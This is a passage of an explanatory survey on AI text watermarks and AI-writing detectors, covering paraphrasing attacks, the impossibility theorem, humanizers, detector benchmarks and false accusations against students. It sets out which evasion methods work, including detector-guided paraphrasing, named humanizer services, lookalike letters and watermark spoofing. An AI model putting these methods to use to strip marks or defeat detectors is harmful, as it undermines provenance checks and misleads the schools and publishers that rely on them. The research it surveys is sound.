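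A watermark also needs less maintenance than a spam filter, because the key's pattern does not depend on the text's topic. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text performed consistently across languages, whereas a trained detector did poorly on languages missing from its training data.

In email, the sender's software can use a secret key to add a DKIM signature to a message. Text watermarks cannot offer the same protection, as Puccetti (2026) explains in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission. A digital signature is very hard to forge but easy to remove. A watermark that survives editing is harder to remove, but someone can change a few words to make the text offensive or false while leaving the provider's mark in place. Mail servers can also treat a missing signature as suspicious when a domain's owner says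 that all its mail should have one. A missing watermark is not suspicious in this way, because human writing does not have one either.

Keeping the key secret also offers little protection against a complete rewrite. Aaronson acknowledged in his first lecture that his method could not detect text that another AI had paraphrased. He has since described an open research question: how to mark the underlying ideas so that the signal survives rewording.

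## Automated paraphrasing against watermarks, 2023–2026

In early 2023, researchers began measuring how much of a watermark survives when another language model rewrites the text. They reached opposite conclusions about whether paraphrasing defeats watermarks, in large part because they tested texts of different lengths and allowed different false positive rates.

### Why rewriting weakens the signal

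A watermark detector checks each token together with the few tokens before it, because those earlier tokens determine which choices the key favours. A paraphrase keeps some of these short sequences, which still count as evidence, and breaks the others. In the broken ones, the paraphraser has picked a token without the key, so under a green-list watermark with γ = 0.5 the token is as likely to be red as green.

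Suppose a fraction r of the sequences survives. In the earlier example, 70% of a 200-token text was green, which gave a z-score of about 5.7. After paraphrasing, the expected green share is 0.7r + 0.5(1 − r), or 0.5 + 0.2r. Only the excess over 50% counts as evidence, so the expected score is

z = 5.7 × r.

If half the sequences survive, the score falls to about 2.8, below the threshold of 4. A text of this length must keep at least 71% of its sequences to stay above the threshold on average.

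A longer text can make up for the loss. The number of tokens needed for an expected score of 4 is

T = 100 / r².

The detector needs 100 tokens if nothing changes, 400 if half the sequences survive, about 1,100 if 30% survive, and 10,000 (roughly 7,500 words) if 10% survive.

Fewer sequences tend to survive when the watermark uses more preceding tokens. If a paraphraser keeps a random 70% of the tokens, a watermark with one fixed green list keeps 70% of its evidence. If each list depends on one preceding token, both tokens must survive, which happens 49% of the time. With four preceding tokens, as in SynthID-Text, all five must survive, which leaves 17% of the evidence. For watermarks otherwise as strong as the one in the example, the length needed for detection rises from about 200 tokens to 420 and then 3,500. Real paraphrasers tend to keep whole phrases, so longer sequences survive more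 often than this.

Paraphrasing replaces the words that carried the evidence, whereas a good-word attack leaves the sales pitch in place. Changing the watermark's key would not help, because a paraphraser would break up the new pattern just as easily.

### The first tests and the dispute over length

For their 2023 tests, Krishna and colleagues trained a paraphraser called DIPPER on different English translations of the same novels. Most earlier paraphrasers had learned from single sentences, but DIPPER could rewrite and reorder whole paragraphs. The team used it to rewrite 300-token passages with a green-list watermark, only once each and without feedback from the detector.

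At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught every watermarked passage from GPT2-XL before paraphrasing, 97.1% after light paraphrasing, and 57.2% after the heaviest. For OPT-13B, a larger model, the heaviest paraphrasing cut detection from 99.9% to 52.8%. The watermark still withstood paraphrasing far better than DetectGPT did. The automatic similarity measure rated about 99% of the light paraphrases and 94–95% of the heaviest as faithful.

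Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, which they released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They studied repeated paraphrasing, in which the attacker rewrites a text and then rewrites the result, and found that detection fell further with more rounds. The dilution arithmetic explains why. If each round preserves half the remaining sequences, three rounds leave one eighth, and the detector needs 6,400 tokens instead of 100. Each round also adds a risk of distorting the meaning.

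Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who had invented the green-list method, replied in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. They argued that paraphrases leave fragments of the original intact, which makes the watermark easier to detect in longer texts. Even when people rewrote the text thoroughly, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

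These findings are compatible. The table applies the dilution arithmetic to a text that was 70% green before paraphrasing, assuming 30% of its sequences survive.

| Length of the paraphrased text | Share detected at a 1% false positive rate | Share detected at 3 false positives in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 26% | 1% |
| 300 tokens | 40% | 3% |
| 1,000 tokens | 93% | 42% |
| 3,000 tokens | Over 99% | Over 99% |

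Someone testing the same watermark and paraphraser would conclude that paraphrasing destroys the watermark if they used 200-token passages and the stricter threshold, but that it hardly matters if they used 1,000-token passages and a 1% false positive rate. Which result is more useful depends on the length of the text and the acceptable false positive rate. A product review may be shorter than 200 tokens and a dissertation far longer than 3,000, but a university that accuses students on this evidence cannot accept a 1% false positive rate.

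### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions, even if the attacker does not know the key or which method the provider used. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark survives only a specified kind of change, such as a limited number of edits.

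The attacker in the theorem has an easier task than a paraphraser, because the new text only has to be an equally good response to the same prompt and can differ in meaning from the original. A student who wants a good grade, for example, may not mind if the essay makes different points.

The proof imagines an attacker who makes a long series of small random changes and rejects any that lower the quality. Eventually the text is close to a random draw from all the good responses the attacker could have reached, and no longer has any connection with the key. The detector then flags it about as often as it flags unmarked text. The argument rests on four premises:

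1. The detector rarely flags a text written without the key.
2. The attacker can tell whether a changed text is as good as the original.
3. A reasonable share of the attacker's random changes preserve quality.
4. A series of such changes can lead from any good response to any other without passing through bad ones, and can do so in a practical number of steps.

If the false positive rate is α, the attacker's chance of success can approach 1 − α. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees about half that (about 45% for a 10% false positive rate), because it covers only watermarked responses of at least median quality. The number of changes the attacker must try is at most proportional to t/ε, where t is the number of accepted changes needed to erase any trace of the starting point and ε is the chance that a change preserves quality.

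Zhang and colleagues reasonably assume that a watermark detector needs a very low false positive rate. As they point out, a professor who checks thousands of submissions would otherwise accuse innocent students. A low rate also means that most good responses to a prompt must be unmarked, so an attacker has good unmarked responses to switch to. If a prompt has only one good answer, the attacker has no alternative, but the provider cannot watermark that answer either.

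The attacker's ability to judge quality is more doubtful. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking a text is no harder than writing one, so the watermarked model could serve as the judge. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic judges' verdicts with people's on 795 edited texts. The best judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, had an F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy) of only 77%. Over hundreds of changes, such errors can let the text deteriorate or block useful edits. The judges were models from 2024 and early 2025, and Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better ones could make the attack viable.

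The third premise is easy to satisfy, because only some changes have to succeed. The objection is that the attack could take a long time. If only one change in a hundred preserves quality, the attacker has to try a hundred times as many. One of the paraphrasers that Harel-Canada and colleagues used took 213 seconds to rewrite a document once, so a long series of rewrites would be slow.

The fourth premise is the most vulnerable. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a story prompt to which *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good responses. Turning one into the other through small changes would probably produce a muddle halfway, which an attacker who insisted on quality would have to reject. They also tested whether altered texts lose all trace of the original. In each test, they took two responses to the same prompt, altered one up to 1,000 times, and had language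 models identify which response the altered text came from. The models were right in all 4,555 tests, although the hardest cases needed stronger models.

That result undermines the proof more than it protects watermarks, because the proof's premises are sufficient for removing a watermark but not all necessary. Ordinary paraphrasing is meant to change the wording and keep the content, so a story can lose most of the token sequences that carried the mark and still have the plot and characters that reveal where it came from.

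Experiments based on the theorem have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues attacked three watermarks on 200-token news passages from the model Llama 2. The average detection z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for green lists, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a version with one fixed list, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a third method. GPT-4 slightly preferred the originals, with average ratings between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 (strong preference for the original) to +1 (strong preference for the altered text). These ratings cover only the texts that lost their watermark.

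Harel-Canada and colleagues found watermarks much harder to remove. They tried seven kinds of change on three watermarks, and counted a watermark as removed when the score fell into the normal range for unmarked text. This happened 26% of the time on average. Human reviewers judged that about 60% of the successfully altered texts they checked had become worse. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to about 10%.

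The average includes single-word replacements that rarely worked, but an attacker would choose a more effective method. Against green lists, the best method removed 32% of the marks, or about 23% after adjusting for the reviewers' quality check. Against the least robust of the three watermarks, the best method removed 75%, or about 49% after the same adjustment. Each adjustment is based on 20 reviewed texts, so the exact adjusted figures are uncertain, but both are well above 10%.

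Zhang and colleagues expected attackers to benefit as AI improved, because stronger models would be better at both changing a text and judging the result.

### Proofs that a watermark survives some edits

The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, and designers can prove guarantees for them. The simplest case is Unigram, by Xuandong Zhao and colleagues, which uses one fixed green list throughout a text, so replacing a token can lower the number of green tokens by at most one. The 200-token example has 140 green tokens and the detection threshold is 129, so it stays detectable after any 11 replacements, even if the attacker knows the list.

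If each list depends on the preceding token, one replacement can affect two positions, and the guarantee covers only 5 replacements. If each list depends on the preceding four tokens, the guarantee covers only 2. These are worst cases, since an attacker without the key will often replace red tokens too. But even 11 replacements change only 5.5% of the text, and a paraphrase usually changes far more. Unigram's fixed list is also a weakness, because an attacker who learns it once can use it against every text.

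Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PURA*, prove a guarantee for a watermark that also carries a message, such as a user number. Without edits, their detector recovered a complete 36-bit message from 91.7% of 200-token texts. For each bit, they prove that the chance of an error is at most

exp(−TΓ² / 2),

where T is the number of pieces of evidence about that bit and Γ is a lower limit on their average strength after editing, on a scale from 0 to 1. As in the dilution arithmetic, halving the strength of the evidence quadruples the amount needed.

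The guarantee is weak for short, heavily rewritten texts. PURA gets at most three pieces of evidence from each token and spreads them over the 36 bits and 4 checking bits, so a 200-token text provides at most 15 per bit on average. If Γ is 0.3, the formula allows an error rate of up to 51%, no better than guessing. The actual rate may be much lower, but the proof does not show that it is.

Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, also hid a message in the text and tested how well it survived when an attacker altered 10% of the tokens. Their recommended version held up best against deleted words and light paraphrasing. After random insertions, the detector still recovered the full message in nearly 60% of cases. Inserting random English words would spoil a text for most readers, so the insertion test shows resistance to damage more than resistance to a usable attack.

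### Watermarks in the meaning of sentences

Another approach puts the mark in something a faithful paraphrase has to preserve. SemStamp, which Abe Bohan Hou and colleagues presented in 2024, marks whole sentences. A separate model represents the meaning of each sentence as a point in a mathematical space, which the method divides into regions. The key and the previous sentence determine which regions are permitted. The language model generates candidates for each sentence until one falls in a permitted region, and the detector counts the sentences that fall in permitted regions. A reworded sentence should stay near the original point, and so usually in the same region. A successor, k-SemStamp, draws the regions around clusters of similar sentences, so that a border is less likely to separate a sentence from its paraphrase.

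The drawback is that a text has far fewer sentences than tokens. If half the regions are permitted, a text of n sentences that all comply has a z-score of √n, so it takes 16 sentences to reach 4. Suppose a paraphrase moves one sentence in five to another region. A sentence is reliable evidence only if it and the one before it both stay in their original regions, which happens 64% of the time, so the detector needs about 39 sentences to reach the same score. Permitting only a quarter of the regions makes each sentence stronger evidence, so 6 unaltered sentences are enough, but the model must write an average of four versions of each sentence instead of two.

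A paraphraser could disturb the pattern further by merging, splitting or reordering sentences. A watermark in the text's meaning also doesn't protect against the attacker in the impossibility theorem, who may change what the text says.

Two other methods use meaning in a more limited way. SIR chooses which tokens to favour according to the meaning of the preceding text, so that rewording the context should have less effect. Adaptive does something similar but marks only tokens where the model has a real choice. In both, the signal still lies in individual tokens, which a paraphraser can replace. SIR was the least robust of the three watermarks in the tests by Harel-Canada and colleagues, with the 75% removal rate given above. Adaptive was the most robust, and the best attack on it removed 45% of the marks, or about 18% after the check on quality.

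### The 2026 comparisons

Until recently, such results were difficult to compare because each team used its own models, thresholds and measures of quality. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, tested six watermarks on three open models, with every detector set to target a 1% false positive rate. They used an automatic judge to score the rewritten texts from 1 to 5, and counted scores of 3 or higher as acceptable quality. The table shows the results, averaged over the three models, when a general-purpose language model simply rewrote each passage.

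| Watermark | Detected before rewriting | Mark removed, as a share of detected texts | Mark removed with acceptable quality, as a share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| Unigram (one fixed list) | 81% | 84% | 63% |
| SIR (lists based on meaning) | 72% | 81% | 55% |
| SynthID-Text | 97% | 89% | 82% |

The last column gives 78% and 70% for the remaining two watermarks. The detector had missed 28% of SIR's texts before anyone rewrote them. Those texts cannot count as removals, so SIR's low figure does not mean that it resisted rewriting well.

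Li and colleagues also give passage counts for SynthID-Text on two of the models. The detector recognised 192 of 200 passages before rewriting. Rewriting removed the mark from 178 of them, and 170 of those 178 were of acceptable quality. A more specialised attack, which had access to the model's token probabilities, removed the mark from 186 of 191 passages, but only 49 of the results were acceptable. The plain rewrite was therefore the more useful attack, although it removed slightly fewer marks.

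With a different set of prompts, the detector recognised only 113 of 200 SynthID-Text passages before any rewriting. This could happen if the answers were short or left little choice of words. Rewriting then removed the watermark from 112 of the 113, and 104 of the results were of acceptable quality.

The automatic judge is the weakest part of this evidence, because no people rated the texts independently. Harel-Canada and colleagues had tested a related judge running on GPT-4-Turbo, and people agreed with about 76% of its approvals. If the same were true here, the 82% for SynthID-Text would fall to about 62%, still far above the 10% average in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. The rewritten passages were also at most 256 tokens long, so the results do not show how much of the signal would remain in an essay of several pages.

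The most effective paraphraser in *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) left none of the 100 Unigram-watermarked texts with a z-score above 3.54, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would have missed them all. The paper reports success rates of only 23% for Unigram and 14% for SynthID-Text, but it counts a success only when the score falls to about the average for unmarked text or lower. An evader only needs to get below the detector's threshold. The paraphrases scored 0.87 out of 1 for similarity to the originals and contained almost no grammatical errors.

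SynthID-Text did better in these tests. Unmarked texts scored an average of 0.501 with little variation, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate would have a threshold of about 0.52. Watermarked texts averaged 0.563. Translating them into another language and back lowered the average only to 0.526–0.530, with similarity of about 0.94, so the detector would still have caught many of them. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it to 0.510 but raised the number of grammatical errors from about 2 per text to 24. The attacks with these older tools that best preserved the text left much of the watermark in place, but the general-purpose model in the MarkSec tests could remove the watermark and still produce acceptable text, as Zhang and colleagues had predicted for more capable models.

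The third watermark tested in *Vaporizer* hides a digital signature in the text, so anyone can check for it without a secret key. Every attack removed this watermark from every text, since even a small change can break a signature. One paraphraser's output had a similarity of 0.86 to the original and far fewer grammatical errors.

DIPPER has also produced lower detection rates in newer tests than it did in 2023. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, used it to paraphrase watermarked text from two models. At a 1% false positive rate, the detectors caught 5–27% of the texts watermarked with green lists and 7–19% of those watermarked with SynthID-Text. These figures do not show how many of the paraphrases were good enough to use.

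An attacker who has worked out enough of a watermark's pattern can also spoof it. Li and colleagues tried two spoofing methods on green-list watermarks. One almost always failed. With the other, detectors accepted 98–100% of the forgeries, and 47–64% were both accepted and of adequate quality.

### Could the evader have used another model from the start?

Janas and colleagues deliberately excluded heavy paraphrasing from their tests. They argue that a thorough rewrite is close to generating a new text, and that anyone who can produce one could often have used an unwatermarked model from the start. Watermarking cannot identify text from unwatermarked models, so on this view a successful paraphrase reveals no additional weakness.

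The argument holds when the unmarked model can do the whole job equally well. Someone who wants a hundred short product reviews gains nothing by having a watermarked model write them and an unmarked one rewrite them. Harel-Canada and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of an attack by requiring the attacker to be significantly weaker than the watermarked model.

Watermarking works less well when rewriting a text takes less skill than writing it. *Watermarks in the Sand* tests this directly. The small model that altered the watermarked text also wrote 40 news passages of its own, and GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked passage every time. Yet the small model helped remove the watermark with only a slight loss of quality. However, a second model judged the changes, and in some experiments GPT-3.5 did the final check and could probably have written an acceptable news passage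 itself.

The gap matters most for difficult work. A modest model may be able to reword a legal analysis or technical report that it could not have written, though it may also introduce errors that the user does not notice. Some evaders also could not choose which model wrote the text, such as an employee who wants to pass off a colleague's AI-written report as their own.

The argument also assumes that the paraphraser does not watermark its output. Krishna and colleagues point out that a watermarked model cannot remove its own mark, because its paraphrase will carry the mark too. If the paraphraser belongs to another provider that also watermarks, the first mark weakens and the second provider's mark appears. The text is still recognisable as AI-written, but the detected mark now identifies the company whose model reworded it instead of the one whose model wrote it. The new mark may be weaker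 than usual, since a paraphraser has to follow the original and has less freedom in choosing words.

Someone who wants to know whether any AI chose a text's words would therefore have to test for every provider's watermark, and each added test raises the chance of a false positive. With ten independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, about 10% of human texts would fail at least one test. Lowering each detector's rate to 3 in 100,000 would reduce the combined rate to 0.03%, but each detector would then need a longer text. Even if every large provider watermarked its models, an evader could run an unwatermarked open model on their own computer. The watermarks' effectiveness would then depend on how well that model could rewrite the text.

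## Paraphrasing against classifiers trained to recognise AI text, 2023–2026

Classifiers trained to recognise AI text resemble spam filters more closely than other AI text detection methods do, because they learn from labelled examples and have no secret key. Their developers can also retrain them on AI texts they failed to detect.

Paraphrasing by any unwatermarked model weakens a watermark. But a provenance classifier is trained to detect the style of AI writing in general, and a language model's paraphrase is still AI writing. Paraphrasing helps the evader only if the classifier scores the paraphrasing model's style as more human than the original model's.

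### Trained networks and predictability tests

Many detectors are neural networks. Developers usually take a language model already trained on general text and train it further to tell human passages from AI ones. Unlike Graham's filter, the network keeps no table of word scores, and it can use word order and sentence structure as well as vocabulary. But what it can detect still depends on its training examples. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a network trained only on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. It caught over 95% of GPT-2's texts in five kinds of writing, but rarely more than 60% of texts by other models.

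Predictability tests, such as DetectGPT, use the probability p that a language model gives each token. A common summary is perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p).

A text has a perplexity of 5 if the model gave every token a probability of one in five. Language models favour words to which they assign a high probability, so their writing usually has lower perplexity than human writing. In RAID, human texts averaged 9.1, GPT-4's 5.0 and ChatGPT's 3.4. But texts from MPT, an open model, averaged 14.0, so a test that only flags low perplexity would rate them as more human than the human texts. Binoculars, one of the stronger tests, divides a passage's perplexity by a measure of how unexpected one model's predictions for that passage are to another model. This corrects for subjects that make any text hard to predict.

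A detector that only measures how predictable a text is isn't trained on labelled examples, so its developer cannot retrain it on successful attacks. The developer can only change the formula, the threshold or the model that supplies the probabilities.

### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier and the RAID benchmark

OpenAI released a trained classifier in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. Kirchner and Aaronson, who had worked on OpenAI's watermark, were among the authors. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the training data paired human and AI texts on the same topic, and the AI texts came from many models. On a deliberately difficult test set, the classifier caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones.

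OpenAI withdrew its AI text classifier on 20 July 2023, citing low accuracy, not evasion. The company had warned from the start that people could edit AI text to get past the classifier. OpenAI could retrain it on successful attacks, but thought it "unclear whether detection has an advantage in the long-term".

Other developers were claiming accuracy of 99% or more, mostly on their own test sets. Dugan and colleagues built RAID as a shared test, with over 6 million texts from 11 models in 8 kinds of writing. They ran 12 detectors, 4 of them commercial, and set each threshold to flag 5% of human texts, except for ZeroGPT, whose false positive rate they could not get below 16.9%. The results also depended heavily on how the model had generated the text. Binoculars caught all the news stories that GPT-4 wrote by always choosing the most likely word, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral, an open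 model, wrote with random word choice and a penalty for repetition.

RAID also included 11 simple attacks, none of which used feedback from a detector. The paraphrases came from DIPPER, the program Krishna and colleagues had used. The table shows the share of AI texts that detectors caught.

| Detector | No attack | Paraphrased | Synonyms swapped in | Lookalike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality (commercial) | 85% | 97% | 97% | 9% |
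| Binoculars (predictability) | 80% | 80% | 44% | 38% |
| RADAR (trained network) | 71% | 67% | 68% | 59% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 67% | 64% | 61% | 66% |
| GLTR (predictability) | 63% | 47% | 31% | 24% |

In Krishna and colleagues' test, which used a stricter threshold, DIPPER made DetectGPT almost useless. In Dugan and colleagues' test, it did little harm to most detectors and made Originality more accurate. They suspect that some rewrites make a text more like a detector's training data, because the rewriting tools date from the same period and learned from similar text.

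Lookalike letters reduced Originality's performance far more. They are the modern version of "V1agra", and programmers can counter them in much the same way, by cleaning up the text before scoring it. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector designed with attacks in mind, reports that such cleaning largely neutralises character-level attacks, but that rewording remains difficult to counter.

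### Plain and guided paraphrasing

Later tests support the finding that plain paraphrasing does not reliably evade classifiers. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used a small open model to reword 400 ChatGPT answers in a less formulaic style. Every detector distinguished the reworded answers from human text at least as well as it had the originals, apparently because the second model added patterns of its own. A second, heavier round of rewriting moved many scores towards the middle of the scale, where a fixed threshold is less reliable. However, *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which trained networks identified ChatGPT answers almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell by 12 to 13 percentage points when the answers were translated, summarised or paraphrased.

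In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues compared plain paraphrasing with a guided version, in which a detector's scores steer the paraphraser's choice of words. They tested both against four trained networks, two predictability tests and two watermarks. For the networks and predictability tests, they used 2,000 AI and 2,000 human texts of about 100 to 500 tokens.

Plain paraphrasing made two of the detectors better at recognising AI text. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It rose from 0.77 to 0.88 for RADAR and from 0.67 to 0.87 for Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker successor to DetectGPT. The gains were much smaller at a 1% false positive rate, where RADAR's true positive rate rose from 12.4% to 14.0% and Fast-DetectGPT's from 32.3% to 32.6%.

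Perplexity helps explain the improvement. The original AI texts and the human texts both averaged about 15, but the plain paraphrases averaged 9.3, which made them easier to pick out. Cheng and colleagues suggest that their paraphraser was a better model than the ones that wrote the originals. If so, plain paraphrasing may not have this effect on text from a current model.

The guided paraphrases averaged about 14 to 17, close to human writing. Those made with the most effective guide lowered detectors' true positive rate by an average of 88% at a 1% false positive rate. GPT-4o gave 87% of guided paraphrases a quality rating of 4 or 5 out of 5.

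That 88% is a relative drop, and it includes the two watermarks. The six classifiers caught an average of only 29% of the AI texts before the attack and 3% afterwards. The one classifier that worked well beforehand, a network called MAGE, fell from 77% to 14%. Cheng and colleagues did not test any commercial detector.

The attack also worked against detectors that had not guided it. In Graham-Cumming's experiment on his own spam filter, by contrast, the attacker found words such as "Berkshire" that only that filter treated as signs of legitimate email. Cheng and colleagues argue that good AI text detectors all learn roughly the same patterns of human writing, so a text that passes one is likely to pass others. An evader may therefore not need access to the detector that a university or publisher uses.

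### A commercial detector that withstood a humanizer

A humanizer is a commercial service that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested one, StealthGPT, against three commercial detectors and an open one. They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four language models write matching passages. They then ran every AI passage through StealthGPT at its default setting.

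Before the AI passages were humanized, the commercial detector Pangram, at a threshold of 0.5, flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. After humanizing, it missed at most 5% for any combination of model and kind of writing, while Originality missed 2% to 21% and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%. eSchool News (2025) describes a separate study, which also included humanized articles, in which Pangram was the only one of five detectors to outperform each of five human experts.

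Cheng and colleagues' findings appear to contradict these, but the two studies tested different attacks. Jabarian and Imas ran the text through StealthGPT, an off-the-shelf service, without using any detector's scores to improve the result, whereas Cheng and colleagues' guided paraphraser used such scores throughout. StealthGPT's output was also sometimes poor. In one published example, a story describes a bill that failed in a state senate vote, but the ending gives "a recent court loss" as the reason.

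The detectors also differed. Both teams tested OpenAI's old open detector, trained on GPT-2's writing, and found that it performed poorly. In Jabarian and Imas's test, it flagged about 95% of human passages at a threshold of 0.5. Pangram is a maintained product, and its developers had already trained a detector to withstand humanizers. Neither team tried a guided attack on an up-to-date commercial detector, so their results do not show whether one would succeed.

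### Humanizers and detector updates

RADAR, from 2023, was an early attempt to make a detector resistant to paraphrasing. Its developers trained a detector and a paraphraser against each other, so that the detector learned from rewrites that became harder to catch. This worked at first, and on the RAID benchmark paraphrasing lowered RADAR's score by less than 4 percentage points. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested the 2023 version, with no further training, on recent AI text that an open humanizer had rewritten. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human texts, RADAR flagged 5% of the humanized ones, which is no better than guessing.

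Wang and colleagues describe *DAMAGE*, a 2025 study in which Pangram's developers Elyas Masrour, Bradley Emi and Max Spero examined 19 real humanizers and then trained a detector to withstand them. Unlike an email provider, a detector company can label examples with certainty without relying on users' reports, because it can put its own AI texts through a humanizer. But it needs access to the humanizer and has to repeat the process when the humanizer changes.

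Training of this kind can be very effective against attacks the developers know about. In a competition based on RAID, reported in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), the two best teams, Pangram and Leidos, scored 99.3% on unaltered text and 97.7% on text altered by RAID's attacks. The teams' detectors, like Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters, faced attacks that did not adapt to them.

Pangram did far worse against a different humanizer, Undetectable AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Gemini 3 Flash produce three versions of each, two by rewriting it and one by writing a new abstract from the article. They then ran everything through Undetectable AI.

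| Detector | AI versions missed before humanizing | Missed after humanizing |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.2 | 14–19% | 97–99% |
| GPTZero | 38–44% | 96% |

The first column includes lightly edited abstracts, which are harder to classify. Pangram had missed fewer than 3% of the abstracts written from scratch. The humanized versions were longer and used fewer long or academic words, but Karr and colleagues did not check whether these versions still described the research correctly.

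Undetectable AI did much worse a few months later. Wang and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard for October 2026, in which 11 humanizers each rewrote 33 AI texts and 7 commercial detectors scored the results. On average, the detectors gave Undetectable AI's rewrites a 0.13 probability of being human, the lowest of the 11, compared with 0.60 for StealthGPT and 0.96 for WriteHuman, the highest. Detector companies may have retrained on Undetectable AI's output in the meantime, but the comparison does not prove it, because the texts, settings and detectors also differed between the two tests. An evader needs only one humanizer that works at any given time, and in October 2026 nine of the 11 averaged 0.60 or higher.

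Humanizing has a drawback for the user, as disguising spam did. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one number, name or quotation in 35% to 65% of the texts that contained any. Many of the altered quotations were only sample phrases, but even when quotations were excluded, ten of the tools altered a name or number in at least a fifth of the texts. WriteHuman did so in 11 of 19. An automatic checker counted these changes, and about one in six of those it flagged may have been harmless. A student can correct such errors by comparing the two versions, though this takes time and some knowledge of the subject.

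Wang and colleagues also found that the predictability tests had become less reliable. They had two 2026 models rewrite 38 passages from US government agencies in a stereotypically formal AI style. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, so they tended to rate the human originals as more machine-like than the AI versions. Wang and colleagues do not know why, though the unusual style may have contributed. On a larger set of 92 passages, they asked a general-purpose model called Jev who had written the text, and it did better than all the specialised detectors they ran. It caught 57% of humanized texts at a 5% false positive rate, but at its default threshold it flagged 24% of the human originals.

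Some writers can do without a humanizer by asking a model to imitate a particular author. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality on text by three leading models. When the prompt was only a few words long, the detectors missed at most 1%. When the prompt included five passages by an author and asked for the same style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality 18%. For scientific writing, they missed 24% to 29%. Imitating a style fooled these detectors far less often than the best humanizers appear to, but it requires no second tool and no rewriting that could introduce errors.

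### False accusations

When AI-written essays evade a detector, a larger share of the essays it flags are human-written. The table shows this for a university that checks 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them written by AI. If paraphrasing cuts the true positive rate from 90% to 20%, the share of flagged essays written by humans rises from 9% to 31%.

| Detector's true and false positive rates | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
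|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 20% and 1% | 200 | 90 | 31% |
| 4% and 1% | 40 | 90 | 69% |
| 26% and 9% (OpenAI's classifier in 2023) | 260 | 810 | 76% |

The third row uses a true positive rate similar to those Karr and colleagues measured on humanized text. The university does not know how many students used a humanizer, so it cannot tell which of the first three rows is closest to its own case.

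A lower false positive rate would help, and the best detectors now seem to have one. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test, while Originality flagged 19, mostly fiction. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports larger differences between tools, some of which wrongly flagged every human text.

A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a true error rate of about 0.6%, and would then wrongly flag about 55 of the 9,000 honest students. Pangram made no errors on Jabarian and Imas's 1,992 passages, which lowers that figure to about 0.15%, or 14 students. With only 200 AI essays caught, about 6% of the flags would then be wrong. These estimates assume that student essays are as easy to classify as the tested passages, which came mostly from published authors, reviewers and bloggers.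 Dugan and colleagues point to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers.

Jabarian and Imas recommend that institutions decide what false positive rate they can accept, then compare how much AI text each detector catches within that limit. With a limit of 0.5%, and on AI passages that had not been run through a humanizer, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of each model's passages and Originality missed between 1% and 23%. GPTZero could meet the limit only by missing every AI passage, because it gave some human passages the same top score as AI ones.

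Detectors may also flag students who use AI only to improve their own writing. When Gemini reworked existing abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% of the results for abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% for recent ones. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. These flags were correct in that a model had chosen some of the words, but many universities allow this kind of help. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini for more than grammar correction, so the rates for simple proofreading may be lower.

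If 500 of the honest students in the essay example had polished their work this way and the detector had flagged half of them, that would have added about 250 accusations, more than the 200 AI essays it caught after paraphrasing. A student who had a model write the whole essay and then paid for an effective humanizer could be less likely to be flagged than one who wrote the essay and asked a model to improve the style.

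Dugan and colleagues oppose any use of detectors in disciplinary cases. Karr and colleagues would allow a score as weak evidence, considered alongside drafts, revision history and the student's explanation of the work.

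## Europe's marking requirement and the first removal tools, 2026

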